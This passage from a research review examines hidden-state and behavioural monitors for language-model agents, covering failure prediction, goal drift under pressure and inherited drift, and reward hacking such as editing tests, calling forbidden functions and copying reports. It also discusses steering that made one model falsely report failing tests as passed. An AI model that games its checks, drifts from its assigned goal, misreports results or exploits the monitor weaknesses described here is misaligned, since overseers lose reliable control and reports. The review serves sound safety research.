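| Average token probability | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 48 features of token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
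| 28 path features | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Pooled probe | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The pooled probe beat the path features in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on Bash, where only about 45 runs succeeded, so that result could easily be due to chance. On average, the path features did no better than the token probabilities, even though one of them, directness, can leak the number of turns.

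Mammen and colleagues did not add the path features to the probe, so combining the methods might still help. The path features also omit the agent's position in the hidden-state space, because they consist only of lengths and angles. All the scores use the complete run, so they measure how well each method recognises a failed run afterwards, not how early it could predict the failure.

### Failing runs and difficult tasks

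Snapshot probes can seem to predict failure very early. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds of a run. They tested three small models in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In TextCraft, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B after one round. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B rose from 0.59 at round 1 to 0.90 at round 3. Adding token probabilities, lengths and error counts to the probe didn't help.

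But a probe can achieve this by recognising a difficult task, without detecting anything wrong with the run itself. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but only 0.50 within either task, because every run of the same task gets the same score.

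They then trained snapshot probes on runs in which two open models attempted each of 500 coding tasks ten times. When successes were compared only with failures on the same task, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.513 and 0.509 over the first ten turns. For the first model, the data ruled out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal. The hidden states contained plenty of other information, including which code repository the agent was working on.

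Ruan and colleagues split their data by task, which doesn't remove this problem. They ran every task four or eight times, so they could make the same within-task comparison.

Task difficulty could also explain some of the gaps in τ-Bench. On its successor, τ²-Bench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run only by how often the agent's other attempts at the same task failed. This score predicted failure with a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent setup. Liang and colleagues ran each task five times in their trigger experiment, so they could check whether step cosines differ between successes and failures on the same task.

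Signals specific to a run become stronger as the run progresses, at least for some agents. In 63,657 coding runs by Llama 3 models, a classifier based on observable behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.51 after one turn and 0.60 after ten. Failures are also easier to predict in weaker agents. Across 17 models in another dataset, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but below 0.50 for the two strongest. Results from small models may therefore overstate how well a monitor would work on a current frontier agent.

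### Uncertainty that becomes informative near the end

Long research tasks show the same delay, even without a within-task comparison. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. It tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three benchmarks, with eight runs per question and a limit of 80 tool calls. At every step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated four measures of uncertainty from its token probabilities.

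At the halfway point, none of these signals had an average AUROC above 0.60. All were below 0.70 at 90 percent of the run, but stated confidence reached 0.85 at the final step. Combining the signals didn't improve early prediction, and using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. The checkpoints are fractions of the final length, which usually makes early prediction look better.

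Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the agent changing direction. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, 87 percent of runs contained a detected switch to another line of search, and runs averaged 8.5 switches. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of whether its final answer will be correct if it later abandons that line. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. A live monitor can't use this directly because nobody knows during the run which switch will be the last.

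A text-based warning sign in coding agents also comes late. The detector in *Strained Coherence* (2026) flagged 16 of 44 runs by a Qwen agent, and 15 of those failed. In the failed runs, the first flag came a median of 84 percent of the way through, nine reasoning steps before the end.

### Reconciling the two findings

The step-cosine differences are compatible with the weak early uncertainty signals, because a small difference between group averages can be real but of little use for predicting the outcome of a single run. If run averages vary by 0.1, the retail gaps correspond to AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.60, about the same as stated confidence halfway through a research task. The step-cosine averages also include the final turns, when a failing agent may already be visibly stuck.

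Differences between the tasks may also make early signals more informative in τ-Bench than in web research, whether they come from hidden states or from the agent's stated confidence. Searching the web changes nothing, so an agent can easily abandon a bad start, but a wrong change to a customer's booking or a program can affect everything that follows. On TerminalBench, where agents work through a command line, Li and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for stated confidence at the halfway point. Agents also switched direction less often there.

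Hidden states can also carry much more information about an agent's current work than about its later results. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained snapshot probes to predict whether the program an agent was editing passed its tests. For the Laguna-XS.2 model on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems, the AUROC was about 0.77 for the current program and 0.55 for the program 25 steps later. On a second benchmark, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65. Even the later figures may not reflect planning, because the median run had only two edits in 52 steps, so the program often stayed the same for a long time. Task difficulty could also help the probes predict later results.

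Some outcomes may be undecided early in a run. Bulut continued partly finished maths solutions several times from the same point. Of 148 cases with mixed results after four attempts, 55 still had between three and five successes after eight. If a run has a 50 percent chance of success from its current state, neither a single hidden state nor the trajectory can reliably predict the result.

A better target would be the chance of success at each step. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) estimates a reward for each step by sampling continuations of the run, then trains linear probes to classify the hidden state as success or failure at that step. Adding step cosines to such a probe would test whether the path helps identify where a run goes wrong.

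### Stopping and restarting runs

The value of a prediction also depends on how the operator uses it. Ruan and colleagues stop a run as soon as any of six probes exceeds its threshold. Each added probe can wrongly stop more successful runs. If two probes each let 98 percent of successful runs continue, between 96 and 98 percent pass both. The researchers therefore set the six thresholds jointly. When they aimed to keep 90 percent of successful runs, the method cut generated tokens by up to 60 percent.

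Stopping runs early saves tokens but doesn't necessarily lead to more solved tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under fixed token budgets. Choosing tasks by their expected difficulty and token use led to up to 3.5 times as many solved tasks as taking them in order. Adding a monitor that stopped runs after five turns didn't improve the results. In their simulations, stopping runs early began to help only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a large budget or 0.93 with a smaller one.

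Li and colleagues found that research agents were more accurate when they restarted after a low-confidence final answer than when they paused to reflect whenever confidence fell during a run. The restarted agent received a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. The two methods used a similar number of steps, and restarting was more accurate for both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

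## Goal drift and cheating in agent runs

An agent can work competently and still end up pursuing a different goal from the one in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this goal drift. They measure it only from the agent's behavior and make no claims about its internal states. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, use a wider definition, in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. By that definition, an agent is drifting if it keeps searching for facts about a film after finding the actress it needed, even though nothing has pushed it toward another goal.

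### A fund manager under pressure

In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, the agent manages a simulated investment fund. The system prompt sets one goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent buys and sells shares at each step, which covers one quarter. Emails and news articles argue for a competing goal, such as profit, but never instruct the agent to switch goals. Each share suits only one of the two goals, so the purchases show which goal the agent is following.

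Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the budget that goes into goal-aligned shares in a baseline run without pressure, and $\phi_e$ the same share in the test run. The drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

If the agent invests 80 percent of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline run and 60 percent under pressure, the score is 0.2.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted under pressure. After 30 quarters, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent in the system prompt to ignore the competing goal greatly reduced the drift.

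In a harder test, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily, notice when that phase was complete, and switch back. The longest temporary phase lasted 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens, and whole runs exceeded 100,000. Longer phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases was exactly zero in all 240 runs. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

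To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the system prompt explains little of the drift. When they instead replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. Bigelow and colleagues explain personas in a similar way, with each earlier exchange adding evidence for how the model should act.

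The drift score can make a sudden change look gradual because it covers all purchases so far. Suppose an agent follows its goal perfectly throughout the comparison run, but abandons it completely after quarter 10 in the test run. Its score is 0 at quarter 10, 0.50 at quarter 20 and 0.67 at quarter 30. Chance alone also produces a positive average score, because when the agent follows its goal more closely in the test run, the difference is counted as zero before averaging over runs. If the differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score is 0.04.

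### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have themselves since been superseded. They used a score that can return to zero when the agent recovers:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{B_{\text{aligned}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here each $B$ is an amount of money at step $t$. The score is 0 if all the money is in goal-aligned shares, 0.5 if it is evenly split, and 1 if it is all in the wrong shares.

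The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-quarter version of the goal-switching test.

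Some of this may be poor portfolio management rather than a change of goal. After the goal-switching transcript, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. The effect was also much weaker in a second environment, where the agent sorted emergency room patients and was told to put insured patients first. Only Qwen3-235B drifted noticeably there after taking over a transcript produced under pressure.

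A monitor that starts recording when a new model takes over could miss inherited drift. The drift is already present in the first hidden state, so subtracting that state as a baseline could remove the signal. Replaying the earlier transcript through the new model would recover the missing part of the trajectory.

### The search for a goal direction

No published study appears to have tracked a goal direction through runs with competing goals like these. Most of the models in the two studies have unpublished weights, but Qwen3-235B's are public, and it readily inherited drift. Researchers could build a direction from its hidden states in runs with clear profit and emissions goals, then test whether the projection onto that direction changes before the purchases do.

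In the closest published work, *Drift No More: Spectral Locking for Long-Horizon Open-Weight Multi-Agent AI*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) tracked the task description instead. They ran 200 conversations, each among ten agents based on Qwen3-8B. They passed descriptions of the task, the agent's role and the current shared information through the model, and used the resulting hidden states to define a small set of directions for each description. A judge model labelled 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted. The cosine between the agent's state and each set of directions was about 0.80 on coherent turns and 0.43 on drifted ones.

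The label and the cosine describe the same turn, so this comparison detects drift but doesn't predict it. An off-topic message would probably also be less similar to the task description in a text embedding. Pramanik and colleagues tested whether the directions matter by strengthening the matching part of each hidden state during generation. Their full system reached 54.1 percent on a memory benchmark. Removing the hidden-state correction lowered the score by 2.0 points, while removing an agent that monitored the others lowered it by 4.5.

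*Goal-Drift Probes* comes closer to a forecast, but it predicts task failure rather than pursuit of another goal. It uses a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. A linear probe identified the type of task from the hidden state with 83.4 percent balanced accuracy, and another predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer after all linear information about the step number was removed. The failure probe may still be detecting which tasks are difficult, and only a within-task comparison could rule that out. Both are snapshot probes, and their high scores leave little room for path features to do better.

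Hidden states also contain some information about an agent's next moves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B while it navigated a grid. The best probe predicted the next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It was less accurate over longer sequences, predicting all of the next five moves correctly only 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

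Text may be enough to catch drift in Shen and colleagues' wider sense. Their supervising model reads the run and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to estimate how much an intervention would change the outcome. If the estimate is above a threshold, the model reasons at length and writes a correction. After training on task outcomes, it raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by an average of 6.66 points, with fewer than one intervention per task. Without that training, the gain was 1.84 points. A hidden-state monitor for the same purpose should have to outperform this text-based one.

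### A direction for tasks that are going badly

Cheating is a clearer event to predict than drift because a transcript shows when the agent edits a test or opens a forbidden file. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues investigated whether a recognisable internal state precedes it in Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B.

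Their "task badness" direction comes from stories each model wrote about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup, and uses no examples of cheating. In some stories the work advanced, while in others fixes failed and old problems returned. The instructions banned emotional language and any statement of how the task was going, so the models had to show this through events. To get the direction, they subtracted the average hidden state of the "going well" stories from that of the "going badly" stories, then removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues.

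To check the result, they showed the models a failing test followed by a sentence saying that the fix had failed for the $N$th time and that the test had taken $M$ seconds. The projection rose with $N$ until about ten failures, then levelled off. Raising $M$ had no comparable effect, so larger numbers alone don't explain the rise.

The researchers then tracked this projection in three kinds of agent run. ImpossibleBench gives the agent a coding task with contradictory tests, so the agent can pass only by cheating. The TACO honeypot gives the agent programming problems it can solve honestly, along with a forbidden function that returns the answer. In CheatBench, a reviewer keeps rejecting the agent's business report, and a competitor's report is available to copy.

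### The rise before cheating

The clearest result comes from Qwen on ImpossibleBench, with 48 cheating runs and 48 runs that failed without cheating. Over the ten turns before the first test edit, the average projection in the cheating runs rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the hidden state's norm. In the other runs, it rose by 0.2 percentage points over the matched period. The two groups separated about five turns before the edit.

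A change in norm is unlikely to explain the rise. If the projection had stayed constant, the norm would have had to fall by 38 percent to produce the same change in the ratio.

After the edit, the projection peaked at 6.5 percent, then fell to 0.8 percent by the last three turns, close to its level in runs on a solvable version of the task. Runs that kept failing without cheating ended at 5.6 percent. A monitor that checked only the end of the run would therefore measure low task badness in the runs that had cheated.

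The researchers measured the rise in each run as the average projection over the three turns before cheating minus the average from ten to twenty turns before. This difference was positive in 85 percent of cheating runs and separated them from the others with an AUROC of 0.77. With 48 runs in each group, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.68 to 0.86.

At some point, 73 percent of the non-cheating runs reached the level at which other runs cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that the rise within a run is a better sign of cheating than any fixed level. They compare the runs to students in an exam, who start from different levels of distress and have no shared threshold for cheating.

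### Does change predict better than level?

The 73 percent figure doesn't show that the rise is the better predictor, because it counts a run that reaches the level at any moment, while the AUROC compares one rise per run at a chosen moment. Long runs have many chances to reach that level. If each of 45 turns had an independent 3 percent chance of reaching it, 75 percent of runs would do so at least once. A fair comparison would also count the non-cheating runs that ever show as large a rise as the cheating runs do, but the paper doesn't report that number.

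The paper also gives no AUROC for the level alone, which is the baseline needed to assess the claim. It compares levels at the moment of cheating using Cohen's $d$, the standardised gap between group averages. For Gemma on ImpossibleBench, $d$ is 0.67, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.68 if the values are normally distributed with equal spread. The difference is larger for Qwen. Under the same assumptions, a $d$ of 1.05 would give the level an AUROC of 0.77, the same as the rise.

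Even if the rise outperforms the level, this may be because it subtracts the run's own baseline. The rise is the difference between two averages, so it does not use the length of each step or changes of direction. It also gives the same value to a steady rise over ten turns and a jump five turns before the edit.

The way the runs were lined up is a bigger problem for prediction. The researchers lined up the cheating runs by the first test edit, which a live monitor can't know in advance. They lined up the other runs by the cheating runs' median turn, so the two groups don't always have the same amount of history. The AUROC therefore shows that the groups differ just before cheating, but not that a monitor could predict when cheating would happen.

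Qwen's readings also average over its reasoning in each turn. In the last turns before an edit, that reasoning may already mention changing the tests, so a text classifier on the same turns is another necessary baseline.

The result also depends on the model and the task.

| Model and task | Cheating runs | Failed runs without cheating | Task badness before cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ImpossibleBench | 48 | 48 | Rises and separates the groups about five turns ahead |
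| Qwen, TACO honeypot | 5 | 19 | Rises and is higher in cheating runs |
| Gemma, ImpossibleBench | 46 | 49 | Rises, with a smaller difference than in Qwen |
| Gemma, CheatBench | 43 | 72 | Separates the groups only at the moment of cheating |
| GPT-OSS, ImpossibleBench | 15 | 15 | Does not separate cheating from honest failure |
| GPT-OSS, TACO honeypot | 14 | 40 | High throughout in both groups |

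In GPT-OSS, the direction still distinguishes struggling runs from successful ones, but it doesn't show which struggling runs will cheat. The researchers suggest that Qwen reasons at length between actions, while GPT-OSS makes one tool call after another with little reasoning. In CheatBench, the instructions leave it unclear whether agents may open the competitor's report, and most agents that opened it did so after no more than one rejection, so failures had little time to accumulate. The direction may therefore be useful only when an agent has tried honestly for a while and recognises that the shortcut is forbidden.

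### Steering against task badness

Steering gives stronger evidence that task badness contributes to cheating, at least in Qwen. The researchers added or subtracted the direction at one layer throughout the model's turns, setting its strength as a fraction of the hidden state's norm. They used one task on which Qwen usually cheated and another on which it cheated less than half the time.

| Steering strength | Cheating, first task | Cheating, second task |
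|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | |
| −0.375 | 10% | |
| −0.25 | 39% | |
| −0.125 | 83% | |
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | | 75% |
| +0.25 | | 87% |

At −0.25, Qwen still identified the contradiction between the tests, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. In the runs where it still cheated, the median turn of the first test edit rose from 45 to 62. Many of the other runs reached the submission limit while it was still trying honest fixes. Some of these might have ended in cheating under a higher limit, so the reduction may be partly a delay.

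Subtracting other directions at the same strength reduced cheating less. Cheating fell to 80 percent with a direction for an impossible task, 77 percent with one for hard work that was still progressing, and 83 percent with one for nostalgia, an unrelated emotion. Subtracting a random direction had no effect. Because subtracting nostalgia lowered cheating by 14 points, some of the reduction from subtracting task badness may not be specific to that direction.

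These results complicate the claim that change matters more than level. Steering by a constant amount lowers the projection at every turn but does not directly change the difference between turns, so it should do little if only the rise mattered. Both findings can hold if the level influences cheating but each run's reading also includes its own unrelated offset, which subtracting an earlier reading removes.

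The steering strength of 0.25 is also about ten times the natural rise of 2.3 percentage points in the recorded runs, so natural variation probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

Stronger steering eliminated cheating because Qwen mistook failure for success, which left it no reason to cheat. At −0.5, it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed in 13 of 20 runs, even right after reading the failure message. In runs without cheating, Qwen pointed out the contradiction in the tests in 99 percent of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, but in only 10 percent at −0.5.

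Ordinary tests would largely miss this problem. When steered at −0.5, Qwen lost 5.8 points on a school mathematics test and 3.7 on a general knowledge test, and it still solved the solvable version of the coding task in all 20 attempts. On a solvable task, treating the test as passed is usually correct. Anyone who steers against this kind of direction also has to check that the agent still reports its own failures.

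Steering had less clear effects in the other two models. Subtracting task badness in GPT-OSS lowered cheating on the honeypot from 18.7 to 4.0 percent. But one of two random directions lowered it further, to 1 run in 146, apparently by making the model reason much longer and solve more problems honestly. The effect was therefore not specific to task badness under the researchers' preregistered rule. In Gemma, cheating on ImpossibleBench fell from 42 to 20 percent when they subtracted the direction at the strongest dose and rose to 56 percent when they added it. Neither subtracting nor adding it made a significant difference on CheatBench.

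### Desperation and progress toward a goal

The closest related direction is the one that represents desperation. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report that *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by Anthropic's interpretability team, identifies directions for many emotions and shows that strengthening desperation increases reward hacking. They add that this kind of cheating can leave no emotional trace in the text, which is a good reason to read hidden states.

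Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared the desperation and task-badness directions in Qwen. Subtracting desperation at a strength of 0.25 lowered cheating to 64 percent, compared with 39 percent for task badness. The two directions had similar effects when added (83 and 87 percent on the second task).

They also split task badness into a part explained by 53 emotion directions and a remainder about the task. The emotional part made up 34 percent of the vector's squared length, yet it alone lowered cheating to 33 percent when scaled to the full direction's strength. The remainder lowered it only to 70 percent. The rise of the emotional part before cheating had an AUROC of 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 for the full direction, and guilt, shame and remorse reached 0.70 to 0.74. So the rise is not unique to task badness, and it isn't possible to tell from these data which negative direction would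 make the best monitor.

A direction for progress should be roughly the opposite of task badness. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction in Qwen3-8B for how likely the current approach is to succeed, similar to the value function in reinforcement learning. It distinguished correct code from buggy code, and steering along it changed the model's confidence. Steering toward higher value also made the model justify its answers less, for example by writing fewer code comments.

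When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt this value axis in Qwen3.6-27B, its cosine with task badness was 0.00. It separated stories of tasks going well and badly with an AUROC of 0.46, about the same as guessing, and task badness scored 0.48 on the value axis's labels. The rebuilt axis reached only 0.71 on its own test data, so it may be a poor reconstruction. Still, two directions that both seem to measure how well things are going can be almost unrelated, so a direction used for monitoring needs to be tested on the behaviour in question, whatever its label.

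### A cheating score and the next action

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested a score based on a direction trained on cheating itself rather than on stories. They used agents based on Qwen, Llama and Falcon models and predicted each next action from information available at the current step, so they did not have to align runs by a future event.

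Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) present the score in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions' hidden states. The agent study also used three versions whose training data contained 5, 10 or 50 percent reward hacking.

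The agents played a modified ALFWorld with extra actions such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. Wilhelm and Kao predicted both "bad" actions, which were invalid, regressive or otherwise undesirable, and "exploits", which were explicit attempts to cheat. The context features included the step number, the previous action and the amount of reasoning allowed. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token.

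| Information used, Qwen | AUROC, bad action next | AUROC, exploit next |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating score | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Entropy | 0.601 | |
| Cheating score and entropy | | 0.744 |
| All internal features and context | 0.667 | 0.756 |
| Name of the fine-tuned version | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The first four rows are published results. The last is calculated from the published action rates by ranking steps only on how often that version of the model took the action.

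The cheating score was almost useless for detecting bad actions in general. Flagging the fifth of steps with the highest scores caught 19.7 percent of the bad actions, about the same as flagging steps at random. Using uncertainty and context raised that to 30.6 percent. Many bad actions are ordinary mistakes, so it isn't surprising that a score for cheating misses them.

The score did much better on explicit exploits. The highest-scoring fifth of steps included 68 percent of them, but exploits made up only 2.5 percent of all steps, so flagging that fifth would produce about 91 percent false alarms. Adding entropy or context slightly lowered the AUROC, though entropy helped a little on the precision-based measure that Wilhelm and Kao prefer. The evidence for the paper's general conclusion that activations need context is therefore much stronger for bad actions than for cheating.

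The last row of the table suggests that the classifier may predict exploits partly by recognising which fine-tuned version produced them. It learned to distinguish the versions, the main results pool all five, and about three quarters of the exploits came from the version trained on 50 percent reward hacking. Knowing the version alone would have predicted exploits better than the score did. The score does seem to contain some information within a version. For the 50 percent version, it reached an AUROC of 0.834 at one reasoning length, but this was the best of several settings and covered only 39 exploits.

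A high score also doesn't mean frequent cheating. The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.97, but chose the easy grader on just 1 percent of steps. The 50 percent version averaged 0.89 and did so on 22.5 percent. (The paper gives its overall exploit rate as 45 percent, but the published totals suggest that this counts each exploit twice.)

Wilhelm and Kao's temporal features describe how the score and entropy change from token to token in the reasoning before one action, not from turn to turn. They include the difference between early and late tokens and the slope over the last fifth. The main table has no row for these features alone, and its "cheating score" row already includes the score's late change and slope. In a breakdown by version and outcome, temporal features were the best feature group in only one of 17 cases, with an AUROC of 0.552.

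Wilhelm and Kao say that their data do not support a universal rise in the score before risky actions. The direction of change also differs between models. In the earlier study of single responses, Wilhelm and colleagues found that the score started high and fell during Llama's reasoning, but rose toward the end of Qwen's. An alarm triggered by a rising score would therefore suit Qwen better than Llama, whose strongest signal comes at the start.
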